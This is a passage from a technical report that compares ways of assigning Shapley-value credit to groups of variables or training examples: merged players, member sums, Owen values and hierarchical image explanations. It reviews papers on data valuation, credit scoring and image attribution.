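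Jullum and colleagues also report large gaps for a non-linear model with independent variables. This model, too, combines at most two variables at a time, so the gaps would be zero if the values were exact. They may come from estimation error, since each expected output was estimated from 1,000 random draws, or from a mistake somewhere in the calculation. Either way, the result is poor evidence that pairwise interactions cause a conflict.

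Their main example is a random forest of 500 trees, trained on 10,302 car insurance records with 23 variables to predict whether a customer had made a claim. They grouped the variables into personal information, track record and car information. Exact Shapley values for three groups require eight values of v, compared with more than eight million for 23 separate variables. The average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273, and the group Shapley values explain why a customer's prediction differs from that average.

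For a single mother of four, two of whom drive, with a 27-mile commute, personal information raised the prediction most. For a 37-year-old father with ten points on his driving record and a licence revoked within the past seven years, the track record raised it significantly. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the prediction, while his track record and, to a lesser extent, his car raised it.

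These explanations are easy to read and seem plausible, and Jullum and colleagues judge them on those two qualities. They don't report member sums for the same customers, so we can't tell from the example how large the conflict is on real data. It would be largest where the model combines several facts from one group with facts from another, for instance if it treated young drivers in a household as a greater risk when the car is fast.

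In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, a shorter paper from the same year, the three researchers try the method on much larger inputs. One model uses a series of daily bank balances to predict whether a customer will default on a mortgage. They divide the series into quarters, so the explanation has four players. Another model uses gene activity to distinguish patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people. Of the 22,283 genes in the data, they kept those that belonged to any of 50 published gene sets and grouped them by set. The fitted model used genes from 23 of the sets. Exact calculation was still impractical with 23 players, so they sampled 5,000 subsets of groups, which introduced some error.

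The method gives up detail. The doctor's explanation doesn't show whether his age, his job or the absence of children at home lowered his predicted risk. Jullum and colleagues consider this a strength in most situations, because it keeps attention on the bigger picture. Someone particularly interested in one variable can keep it as a separate player and group the rest, but this changes the partition and can alter the values of groups whose members have stayed the same.

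## Second view: a group is worth the sum of its members

When each group is one player, regrouping the other variables can change a group's value. Adding up the members' individual Shapley values prevents this. Analysts often use this sum for convenience, but Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue for it on principle in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, where they prove that it is the only rule that satisfies five axioms.

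Their subject is data valuation, which divides credit for a trained model among its training examples. The players are the training examples, v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, and each group is the set of examples held by one data owner. Their theorem depends only on the values of v, so it also applies when the players are words in a sentence.

### Splitting a group to collect more

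Suppose one person owns variables 1 and 2 in the four-variable game, and another owns variables 3 and 4. If each pair is one player, the merged-player values are 13.5 for {1,2} and 7.5 for {3,4}. If the second owner registers variables 3 and 4 as separate players, their values are 5 each, or 10 together, and the value of {1,2} falls to 11, even though the value function is the same.

The first owner can do the same. This table gives the totals for the first and second owner:

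| | {3,4} as one player | 3 and 4 as two players |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} as one player | 13.5 and 7.5 | 11 and 10 |
| 1 and 2 as two players | 15.5 and 5.5 | 13 and 8 |

The first owner gains 2 by splitting and the second gains 2.5, whatever the other does. If both split, they get 13 and 8, which are the member sums. Giving each owner its member sum from the start therefore matches what it would get by splitting as far as possible, so neither owner can gain by splitting.

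Lee and colleagues call this kind of splitting a *shell company attack*, since the owner poses as several smaller firms. It is Harsanyi's paradox in reverse, because two partners who lose by appointing a joint negotiator would gain by dismissing him.

### The five axioms

Lee and colleagues adapt Shapley's four axioms to groups and add a fifth. As before, v(∅) is set to zero.

- *Null player.* A group gets zero if no subset of its members ever changes v.
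- *Symmetry.* Two groups of equal size get the same value if their members can be paired off so that replacing any members of one group with their partners never changes v.
- *Linearity.* If v is a weighted sum of two value functions, a group's value is the same weighted sum of its values under the two.
- *Efficiency.* In every partition, the values of the groups add up to v(N).
- *Faithfulness.* A group that belongs to two different partitions gets the same value in both.

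This report calls the last axiom *partition invariance* because "faithful" usually describes an explanation that matches what the model does. Merged-player values satisfy the other four axioms, so only partition invariance rules them out. Efficiency is also needed. Kucharczuk and Skibski's Union Shapley value is partition invariant because it depends only on the group itself, but its values don't always add up to the output.

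The proof starts with the partition in which every variable is its own group. There, the first four axioms reduce to Shapley's, so each variable must get its Shapley value. If some variables are then merged into a group S, the remaining variables are single groups in both partitions, so they keep their Shapley values by partition invariance. By efficiency, S gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. By partition invariance again, S has the same value in every other partition that contains it.

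Only the first step uses Shapley's formula. If we valued single variables in some other way that added up to the total, efficiency and partition invariance would still imply that a group's value is the sum of its members' values. The disagreement is therefore about whether a group's value should depend on how the other variables are grouped.

The null-player axiom is weaker than it looks, since it applies to a group only if no subset of the group ever changes the output. Suppose variables 1 and 3 together raise the output by 1, and variable 2 cancels the effect. Adding or removing {1,2} as a block never changes the output, so its merged-player value is zero. But the Shapley values of variables 1, 2 and 3 are 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6, so the members of {1,2} sum to −1/6. This sum is informative if variables 1 and 2 are separate inputs, but if they are two halves of a word, it comes from inputs containing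 only half the word, which no reader would see.

### When splitting pays

Lee and colleagues also give a condition under which splitting a group of training examples raises its total value on average. Let Ū(s) be the average performance of a model trained on s examples drawn at random from the same source. Their Proposition 1 requires, for every s,

Ū(s+3) − 3Ū(s+2) + 3Ū(s+1) − Ū(s) > 0

At s = 0, the left side is the average interaction effect among three examples, by the inclusion-exclusion formula. Three-way interactions matter here because they determine how much an owner with one rival gains by splitting a holding in two. By the gap formula, the owner gains 1/6 of the interaction among the two halves and the rival.

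A graph of Ū against s is called a *learning curve*. Most people expect diminishing returns, with each new example adding less than the one before. The condition, which economists call *prudence*, also requires the decline in those gains to slow down. In the following invented cases, one owner has two examples and a rival has one:

| Performance with 0, 1, 2 and 3 examples | Left side of the condition | Owner's value as one player | Owner's value as two players |
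|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 12, 14 | 2 | 9 | 9.33 |
| 0, 5, 9, 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | −2 | 3 | 2.67 |

The second curve has diminishing returns, but its gains fall by the same amount each time, so splitting doesn't help the owner. In the third, performance improves slowly at first and then faster, and the owner loses by splitting.

Lee and colleagues point to evidence that performance levels off as a model gets more data of the same kind. This makes the condition plausible but doesn't guarantee it at every size. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, it can satisfy the condition at all sizes only if it always improves, and by ever smaller steps. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured the learning curves of many standard methods on 265 datasets and found significant departures from this pattern in about 14% of the curves. The rate was 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9%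 for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network.

Those curves must break the condition somewhere, and others may too, since Yan and colleagues didn't test it directly. Splitting can still benefit the owner on such a curve, because the owner's gain is an average over many training-set sizes. More seriously, the proposition assumes that all owners draw their examples from the same source, which is unrealistic when one has pictures of soft drinks and another has pictures of phones.

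### The experiments

In their simplest test, Lee and colleagues trained logistic regression models to separate two classes of points. They used two groups of 100 training points each and measured accuracy on 200 others. They kept the first group whole and split the second into two, three and then four parts. As the second group was split further, the first group's value as a single merged player fell, while the sum of its members' values held steady.

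They describe this experiment as qualitative, but we can estimate the rough size of the effect. The centres of the two classes are six standard deviations apart, so even 25 points should be enough to train a nearly perfect classifier. If any one group is enough to train such a classifier, all groups share the credit equally, and the first group's share falls from 1/2 with two groups to about 1/5 with five.

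The second test concerns payments to copyright holders. An earlier proposal, the Shapley Royalty Share, pays owners in proportion to the merged-player value of their images. Lee and colleagues further trained the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the logos of 23 brands, then measured the effect of adding 30 images each from Google, Sprite, Vodafone and Starbucks. For each brand, they generated 20 images with the prompt "A logo by" followed by the brand's name, and used the average log-likelihood of those images under a retrained model as v.

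The shares were calculated with each brand as one group, then again with Google's and Sprite's images each split into sets of 20 and 10. Splitting substantially increased these two brands' royalty shares and reduced the others'. After the split, Google and Sprite had higher shares than Vodafone even for images made with the Vodafone prompt. Shares based on member sums, however, stayed about the same.

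The third test used records of 442 diabetes patients, 350 of them for training. The model, a ridge regression, predicted how far the disease would progress in a year. Lee and colleagues divided the patients into groups by sex, age band, body-mass band and every combination of these, which gave seven partitions with between 2 and 18 groups. To value young patients, they added up the values of all the groups containing young patients. The young ranked first under every partition with member sums, but with merged-player values each of the three age bands ranked first under at least one partition.

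The member sums stay stable in these experiments because of how they are defined. Young women and young men together have the same members as young people, so their member sums must add up to the sum for young people. The experiments can only show that the estimates are accurate enough to preserve this total. They are more informative about merged-player values, which could have changed very little but changed enough to alter rankings. Each sample for the logo result took nearly 30 hours, so the result comes from a single run with only two samples per step of the estimate, and the exact shares are not very reliable.

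Jullum and colleagues objected that member sums take longer to compute. Lee and colleagues shorten the computation by estimating the sum without first estimating each member's value. In simulated games with 64, 128 and 256 players and a limit of 20,000 evaluations of v, their method had the lowest average error of the eight they compared. Their guarantee depends on the assumption that the effect of any one training example shrinks as the training set grows. The equivalent assumption generally fails for words in a sentence, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a long sentence.

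### From training data to model inputs

None of these experiments divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Even the diabetes test, which Lee and colleagues present as explainable AI, assigns credit to patients in the training data, not to variables such as blood pressure. The theorem also applies to inputs, but the reason for wanting partition invariance applies less easily, because the words of a prompt have no owners who could profit by registering under several names.

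*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) studies markets in which inputs do have owners, because different firms supply the variables for a forecast and get paid by Shapley value. More often, the analyst who chooses the units is the one with something to gain. Suppose that variables 1 and 2 in the four-variable game describe a loan applicant's age, and the lender wants age to look less important. Age gets 13.5 of the 21 points (64%) if the lender reports variables 3 and 4 as one player, but 11 (52%) if it reports them separately. The lender can therefore lower age's share without changing the model or the way it records age. With member sums, age gets 13 points either way.

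Proposition 1 doesn't predict the direction of such a change, because words and columns are not interchangeable draws from one source. Splitting a group raises its total value when positive interactions span several groups, while merging raises the total when those interactions are negative. An analyst who can try different partitions may be able to raise or lower a value.

Summing the members' values also helps honest analysts. Two teams that explain the same prediction but group the variables differently can compare the values of any group they share, and a reader can split one group into its parts without changing the values of the others.

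But partition invariance also rules out a correction that one might want. In the contract example, the 19 words of the clause have values that sum to 0.95, and the one other word that the model requires gets 0.05. An equal split seems fairer if the model treats the clause as a unit, but under partition invariance the single word must keep its 0.05 even when the clause is merged. The axiom is a sensible protection against arbitrary groupings, but it is much harder to justify when there is evidence for a particular grouping.

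### The choice of the smallest variables

The main objection to the member sum is that it still depends on the choice of the smallest variables, even though it does not depend on how those variables are grouped. The axioms take the set N as given and do not cover what happens if N changes. The word "thunderstorms" got a larger value with tokens as the variables than with words, and the sums for an encoded category changed with the choice of columns.

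Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, make this point about data markets. If two owners' datasets are useless without each other, each owner gets half the credit, but an owner who splits a dataset into k essential parts gets k/(k+1) of it. Member sums prevent this gain only if the parts were already separate variables, in which case the owner was already getting the larger share. Member sums don't stop someone from submitting a book as 300 pages when everyone else submits whole books.

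Game theorists encountered the same difficulty earlier. In *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008) studied agents who contribute skills to a joint project over the internet, possibly under false names. If each agent gets the sum of its skills' Shapley values, it gains nothing by splitting into several identities or by sharing one identity with other agents. It can still gain by hiding a skill. In their example, a project needs skill a and either b or c. The Shapley values are 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c, so an agent with both b and c gets 1/3. If that agent declares only b, then a and b are equally necessary, and the agent gets 1/2.

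One reply is that the smallest variables are often less arbitrary than the groups. A language model has a fixed way of splitting text into tokens, so two people explaining the same model can start from the same list. Medical records similarly have one entry per patient. This reply is weaker when comparing models that split text differently, or for images, where computing a value for every pixel is usually impractical and someone has to choose larger regions.

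### Credit shared among dependent variables

Redundant variables cause a related problem. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with variables A and B, and add C, an exact copy of B. When missing variables are filled in conditionally, knowing C gives the same information as knowing B. If the output rises by 1 only when the information in both A and B is available, the values are the same as for the three skills. A and B get 1/2 each before the copy is added, but adding it raises A's value to 2/3 and leaves B and C with a combined 1/3.

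Neither B's new value nor the sum for {B,C} equals B's earlier value. Kumar and colleagues warn that this could affect a fairness audit if B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking variable that always matches it. Two auditors who disagreed about whether to include C would report different numbers for effectively the same model.

If B doesn't interact with A, the copy does less damage. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) shows that a fully correlated partner roughly halves a variable's Shapley value, as in the toy case where two identical variables got 2.5 each. Summing restores the full 5 if both copies are in the same group, but if they are in different groups, each group gets 2.5.

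Copying a variable can also take credit from someone else. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers who offer identical variables and get 1/2 each. If one of them lists the variable twice, there are three identical players, and that seller gets 2/3. Summing the members' values doesn't prevent this, because the copy counts as a new variable. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which they call the copier attack. They suggest removing duplicates first, and consider a general defence against both copying and splitting an open problem.

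Chen and colleagues report that correlated variables cause difficulty for many other explanation methods too. One response is marginal filling-in, which gives no credit to a copy that the model ignores. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* proves that this removes the incentive to submit copies in the markets it studies. Marginal filling-in doesn't help explain a model that has learned to use both copies, because both then affect the output.

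Others change the orderings that the Shapley value averages over. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to use only orderings in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy caused by the original gets zero. They object that the results depend heavily on how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines such restrictions with adjustable weights for each contributor, which can reflect trust or risk. The contributions in any single ordering add up to the total, so their averages do too. Summing these values over a group therefore preserves partition invariance, although they are no longer Shapley values.

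Burnat and Davidson instead group copies and near-copies into clusters and treat each cluster as one player. In their tests with duplicated and slightly altered data, cheating owners collected 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times with clustering. Their method applies the merged-player calculation before any summing. It works only if the software can recognise the copies, and someone must decide how similar two examples have to be to count as one.

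## Third view: credit is divided between groups and then within them

When a cluster of copies counts as one player, its owners still have to divide the payment among themselves. Similarly, treating a word as one player gives the word a value but none to its individual tokens. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a value that first divides the output among the groups in a partition, then divides each group's amount among its members.

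### Orderings that keep a group together

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the variables can arrive. The *Owen value* averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. Shuffling the groups, and then the members within each group, produces such an order at random. With the partition {1,2}, {3}, {4}, this leaves 12 of the 24 orders of the four-variable game. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 is excluded because variable 3 comes between variables 1 and 2, which belong to the same group.

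| Position of {1,2} | If 1 comes before 2 | If 2 comes before 1 | Average for 1 | Average for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 adds 0, 2 adds 6 | 2 adds 0, 1 adds 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 1 adds 0, 2 adds 6 | 2 adds 0, 1 adds 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Last | 1 adds 0, 2 adds 21 | 2 adds 3, 1 adds 18 | 9 | 12 |

Each position has probability 1/3, so variable 1 gets 5 and variable 2 gets 6. Their sum is 11, the value {1,2} gets as a merged player.

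The credits of a group's members always add up to the credit the group would get as a single player. Suppose a group S arrives when the variables in Q are already present. Its members arrive one after another, so their contributions add up to v(Q ∪ S) − v(Q), which is what S would add as a single player.

For the general formula, suppose the variables are partitioned into m groups, and variable i belongs to a group S with s members. Let A be any collection of the other groups, U(A) the set of all variables in the groups in A, and K any set of members of S other than i.

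Owen(i) = Σ over A, Σ over K of ( |A|! (m − |A| − 1)! / m! ) × ( |K|! (s − |K| − 1)! / s! ) × ( v(U(A) ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(U(A) ∪ K) )

The first fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in A come before S. The second is the probability that exactly the members in K come before i within S. Interaction effects again give a shorter version, with b(T) as the number of groups that T touches:

Owen(i) = Σ over all T that contain i of I(T) / ( b(T) × |T∩S| )

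The effect of 12 that needs all four variables involves three groups, so each group gets 4. Variables 1 and 2 share a group, so they get 2 each.

The Owen value divides the 11 points between variables 1 and 2 using v({2,3,4}) = 3, which the merged-player calculation did not use. If that value were 0, each variable would get 5.5. This extra detail takes more computation. According to *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, the computation for one variable grows with 2^(s + m). Fifty variables in five groups of ten need about 82,000 values of v, compared with 32 for the merged players.

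The Owen value keeps Shapley's efficiency, linearity and null-player axioms but not symmetry (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Dimensions of Power*). For example, if the output is 1 only when variables 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and 0 otherwise, the three have identical roles, but grouping 1 and 2 gives them values of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Owen replaces symmetry with two narrower conditions. Members of the same group that always make the same difference must get equal values, and groups that always make the same difference as blocks must get equal totals. The Owen value is the only one that satisfies these two conditions and the other three axioms.

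Other rules also give members values that add up to the merged-player value. The *two-step Shapley value* gives each member its Shapley value in a game played by its group alone, then divides the rest of the group's total equally. In the four-variable game, variables 1 and 2 get 3 each from the first step and 2.5 each from the second. Because the remainder is divided equally, a variable the model ignores can receive part of it. The Owen value gives such a variable nothing, which seems a good reason to prefer Owen's rule for explanations.

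### Consistent totals, but only within a partition

In an Owen explanation, the values of a word's tokens add up to the value of the word. But the group total of 11 still conflicts with 13, the sum of the members' Shapley values. The Owen values add up to 11 because each variable in the group receives 1 less than its Shapley value.

Other partitions give other totals:

| Partition | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 | Total for 1 and 2 |
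|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 6 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 13.5 |
| {1}, {2}, {3,4} | 7 | 8.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 15.5 |

Merging variables 3 and 4 raises variable 1's credit from 5 to 6, even though variable 1's own group stays the same. Therefore, if an owner of training data could gain by splitting a holding under merged-player values, the owner can gain just as much by splitting it under Owen values. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues warn against comparing scores across partitions, because a new partition creates a new game.

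Grouping can greatly change the values of single words. In the contract example, grouping the 19 words of the clause lowers each one's value from 0.05 to about 0.026 and raises the value of the one word outside the clause from 0.05 to 0.5. A reader who sees only the word-level values might conclude that this word is 19 times as important as any word in the clause, even though masking any one of the 20 words has the same effect.

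### Late payments and credit scores

The main argument for respecting groups in finance is that a lender can record the same facts in several ways. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a model that predicts default from the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and one other variable. Masking a variable sets it to zero. In their example, the customer has no payments in the first category but many in the second. Either the long-overdue payments or the other variable alone is enough to raise the predicted probability of default from almost 0 to almost 1, so the late payments get half the credit.

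The lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Now three variables are each sufficient, and the two that describe late payments together get 2/3. The merged-player value of the late-payment group is 1/2 in both cases, since masking the whole group hides the same information however the lender records it.

Member sums can also fall when a variable that raises the prediction increases. In another of their examples, two measures of late payment raise the predicted risk and a third variable lowers it. When one of the late-payment measures doubles, the sum for the pair falls from 1.33 to 1.16, while the merged-player value stays at about 1. Chen, Chen and Ye call the fall absurd. It happens because the third variable could cancel either measure before the increase when the other was masked, but can cancel only one of them afterward.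 Its value therefore rises from −1/3 to −1/6, and since the total is fixed at about 1, the sum for the pair has to fall.

I find this less absurd than they do. The merged-player value avoids the fall by never masking one measure without the other, but it also gives the third variable an attribution of zero, even though that variable can cancel either measure alone. Hiding that effect is reasonable if nobody would want to consider the two measures separately.

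The next example uses a public credit-scoring dataset with ten variables. Three counts of late payments form one group, the debt ratio and income form another, and two counts of loans form a third. The other variables stay single. The example applicant has two payments at least 90 days late, two that are 60 to 89 days late, and five that are 30 to 59 days late. Moving one of those five payments into the 60-to-89-day category makes the applicant's record worse. The total for late payments nevertheless falls under summed Shapley values and under *Integrated Gradients*, a method that follows the model's slope from the baseline to the input, but it doesn't fall under summed Owen values.

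The example of one applicant only illustrates this result, but it can also be proved. If the model never lowers the risk when a payment becomes more overdue, then v can't fall for any set that contains the whole group, and neither can the merged-player value. Chen, Chen and Ye recommend the Owen value on this basis. But every property they prove for groups concerns the group totals, which are the same under the merged-player value, so their argument doesn't bear on how to divide the total among the three counts.

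### Groups within groups

Groups can contain smaller groups, as paragraphs contain sentences and sentences contain words. The Owen value extends to such a hierarchy by repeating the same division at every level. If each group splits into exactly two parts, the rule is simple. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write it as a recursion. For a variable i in the part T₁ of a group that splits into T₁ and T₂, with the variables in Q already present,

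Owen(i; Q, T₁ ∪ T₂) = ½ Owen(i; Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Owen(i; Q, T₁)

The other part arrives first half the time. The recursion ends at a region T that doesn't split any further, whose members share v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) equally.

The shape of the tree can change the values greatly. Suppose we first split {1,2,3} from {4}, then separate 3 from {1,2}, and finally separate 1 from 2. Variables 1 to 4 then get 4.5, 5.25, 3.75 and 7.5. Variables 3 and 4 play identical roles in v, but variable 4 gets twice as much because it splits off earlier. The pair {1,2} gets 9.75, compared with 13.5 if the first split is into {1,2} and {3,4}. In any such tree, a variable that splits off after d divisions gets 1/2^d of an effect that requires all the variables.

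SHAP's *partition explainer* applies this recursion to images. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the software divides the picture into rectangles by repeatedly cutting across the longest side, regardless of what the picture shows. It can't split every region down to single pixels because that would take too many masked images. Five rounds of splitting every region take 682 masked images and produce only 32 regions, and a sixth round raises the total to 2,730. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would need about 16 rounds to reach single pixels.

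The software therefore limits the number of masked images it uses. It starts with the whole picture as one region with the value v(N) − v(∅), and repeatedly splits the region that currently has the highest value. Each split requires two more masked images. When the software reaches the limit, it divides each remaining region's credit equally among its pixels. The values add up to v(N) − v(∅) at every stage, because a split only redistributes credit within a region.

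### Trees built from colour

A rectangular grid can cut a dog in half at the first step. ShapBPT uses the same recursion and budget but builds its tree from the picture. It begins with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest score:

colour range² × area × √perimeter

Patches of clear sky merge early, while a white dog and the dark wall behind it merge late. The area term keeps the tree balanced, which matters because a region's depth affects its credit. Rashid and colleagues expect regions of similar colour and coherent shape to have similar Shapley values, so that a few cuts should be enough to locate an object.

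They tested the method in seven experiments, each with several hundred images. Four used ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects in them, and the other three covered object detection, facial features and defects in hazelnuts. They compared ShapBPT with the grid and with LIME, which explains a picture through segments fixed in advance, allowing each of the three 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluations. They also tested methods that use the network's internal gradients, such as GradCAM.

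Two of their scores track the model's output as the software adds or removes pixels in order of attributed importance. The other two measure how well the most important pixels overlap with the outline of the object. ShapBPT generally scored better than the grid and the other methods, and even with 100 evaluations it beat most of them. With the ResNet50 classifier, however, the grid did slightly better than ShapBPT when adding pixels and worse when removing them, and GradCAM matched ShapBPT's overlap with the objects.

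Some of these results measure only speed. One experiment replaced the network with an ideal model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are present. Pixels don't interact in that model, so every tree eventually gives each object pixel an equal share of the output and each background pixel zero. ShapBPT scored better because it got closer to those values within the allowed number of evaluations. The test of how scores improve between 100 and 2,000 evaluations uses the same model, so it also can't show which grouping is better.

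With real networks, the two trees have different exact values, and the scores reflect both this difference and estimation error. A balanced tree would need only about 170 masked images for a picture cut into 16 regions. Running both trees to completion on such pictures would keep differences in speed from affecting the comparison.

Another weakness of the overlap scores is that they measure how well an explanation matches an outline drawn by a person. A tree based on colour tends to follow such outlines whether or not the network relies on the outlined object. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not use the whole object, but argue that this doesn't bias the comparison because every method faces the same conditions. I don't think equal conditions rule out bias. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, the correct explanation gets a low score, and the method that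 traces the boat most closely gets the highest.

A test of the tree itself supports the same conclusion. On 100 images with a budget of 100, removing colour from the merging rule lowered the best overlap with the object by 24%, while removing the perimeter lowered it by 4%. Colour clearly helps to find objects with a small budget. Scores based on adding and removing pixels would be more informative about the network, but they depend only on the order of the pixels, not on how much credit each region gets.

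Twenty graduate students also ranked four explanations for each of four images. They placed ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, GradCAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the grid in 6%, though ShapBPT's advantage over GradCAM was only marginally significant (p = 0.079). The students said they preferred crisp pictures with little noise. Crispness is useful in an explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right about the model.

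### Trees built from the model's responses

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, object that colour and position indicate little about meaning. O-Shap first finds edges in the picture and treats the areas they enclose as segments. It then runs the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the picture masked by an average value, and merges neighbouring segments that give similar outputs. This continues until one segment covers the whole picture, usually after four or five levels. O-Shap then calculates Owen values on the resulting hierarchy.

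O-Shap's hierarchy is meant to have the *positive T-property*, which means that if the model recognises a dog in a small segment, it should also recognise one in any larger segment that contains it. The proof that O-Shap guarantees this assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores. That assumption fails when segments interact. For example, if two neighbouring segments each score 1 alone but 0 together, O-Shap would merge them because their individual scores are identical, and the merged segment would lose the label.

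Similar scores are also weak evidence that a model uses two segments together. In the four-variable game, every variable scores 0 on its own, so O-Shap's rule can't distinguish {1,2}, which has a joint effect of 6, from {3,4}, which has none.

They make a similar mistake in arguing for the Owen value. The null-player axiom gives zero only to a pixel that never changes the output, even when its neighbours are masked. They criticise it for giving zero to any pixel whose neighbours make it redundant, which it does not do, and the Owen value satisfies the same axiom. They propose instead that every member of a group should get zero if the group never changes the output as a block, but the Owen value breaks this rule. In the earlier case where variables 1 and 3 together raise the output by 1 and variable 2 cancels the effect, the group {1,2} gets zero, but its members get 1/4 and −1/4.

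The experiments cover five image datasets, including brain scans and faces, and one set of census records. For ImageNet-S50 and a ResNet50 classifier, they compare O-Shap with six other methods. These are the scores for O-Shap, for SHAP, and for h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method that also uses a grid:

| Score | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
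| Share of attribution on the target | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Match with a box around the object | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |

O-Shap does clearly better on overlap, hardly differs from SHAP on the second score, and does worse than both on the third. None of these differences shows the effect of the grouping alone. Measuring that effect would require the same Owen calculation with different segments, and Zhou and colleagues compare O-Shap's segments with a grid and with colour-based segments only in sample pictures. Those pictures look more focused with O-Shap. In the brain scans, its attributions also concentrate on the tumour, while SHAP's spread across the brain. This is an improvement only if the network ignores the surrounding tissue.

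They report computing time in seconds and don't give a common limit on the number of masked images. O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per image, SHAP took 3.65 and h-SHAP took 0.48. Exact Shapley values for 50,176 pixels are infeasible to compute, so the SHAP figures must come from an approximation with an unknown error. O-Shap presumably uses an approximation too, because by their own estimate its computation grows at least with the square of the number of pixels, which would mean billions of evaluations per image. The localisation scores therefore combine the effects of the choice of segments, the definition of the values and the quality of the estimates.

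### When the model doesn't follow the tree

The choice of hierarchy fixes in advance which combinations of variables are included in the Owen value's calculation. The calculation treats the branches as natural units even if the model relies on a combination that crosses several of them, such as a dog's collar and the lead in its owner's hand.

Rashid and colleagues reply that their tree is not a fixed segmentation. If a region matters, the software can keep splitting it, whereas LIME is limited to its initial segments. This fixes regions that are too coarse but not wrong branches, because even a tree that goes down to single pixels never gives the model an input that combines half of one distant branch with half of another. They note that Owen values generally differ from Shapley values for this reason, so more computation would not make the two converge.

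O-Shap instead uses the model's outputs to shape the tree. This approach is better in principle, but testing segments one at a time misses the joint effects that would justify putting them in the same branch.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues defend the restriction when there is reason to think that some combinations would never form. This makes sense for political parties whose members always vote together. But masking software can produce any combination of inputs, so for explanations the restriction is justified only if some combinations are meaningless to the model or the reader, as half a word often is.

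Chen, Chen and Ye base the groups on knowledge of the subject. For example, three counts of late payments describe one characteristic of a borrower, and in fraud detection, the numbers of transactions on successive days describe how busy an account is. Chen, Chen and Ye recommend grouping variables when there are several equally reasonable ways to record them. This justifies a group but doesn't show that the model treats it as a unit. Such a group may be enough for a borrower who wants to know how much late payments affected a decision, but an engineer looking for the combination of inputs that caused a mistake needs evidence from the model.

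## Fourth view: count only interactions that involve the whole group

Zheng, Deng and Zhang build their group attribution from interaction effects, which are one source of evidence about which inputs a model combines. They think that conflicts exist naturally in AI models and that researchers should accept and explain them, whereas Lee and colleagues choose a definition that rules conflicts out. On Zheng and colleagues' account, the attribution for a word differs from the sum of its tokens' attributions because the model also uses some of those tokens without the others.

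### AND and OR interactions

The interaction effects used so far are AND effects, like that of "raining cats and dogs", which needs all four words. But in the review "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective alone shows that the reviewer disliked the film. Li and Zhang (2023) call this an OR interaction in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*. Its effect is present unless all of its members are masked.

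Suppose a model's score is 0 when both adjectives are masked and −4 when either or both are present. If we use only AND effects, each adjective has an effect of −4, and the pair has an effect of +4 to correct the double counting. A positive effect is an odd way to describe two criticisms. A single OR effect of −4 gives the same four scores.

To use both kinds of effect, Li and Zhang split the value function into two parts, so that v(L) = v_and(L) + v_or(L) for every set L. The AND effects come from applying the earlier inclusion-exclusion formula to v_and. The OR effects have their own formula:

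I_or(T) = −Σ over all L ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) × v_or(N∖L)

This formula masks the variables in L and keeps the rest, N∖L. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* that one can calculate an OR effect as an AND effect by swapping the roles of present and masked variables. If the whole score for the two adjectives goes into v_or, the formula gives −(−4 + 4 + 4 + 0) = −4 for the pair and 0 for each adjective.

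Adding up the active effects recovers the output for any masked input:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over all non-empty T ⊆ S of I_and(T) + Σ over all T that overlap S of I_or(T)

Zheng and colleagues call this the *universal-matching property* and say it ensures the explanation is faithful. Papers on language models still rely on it, including *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026). The second paper assigns the output of the fully masked input to the AND part.

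The effects are guaranteed to match all 2^n outputs, but this does not show that the model works by combining them. Li and Zhang show that AND effects alone can match every output, as can OR effects alone. The guarantee therefore holds for any value function, even a list of random numbers.

### Choosing the split

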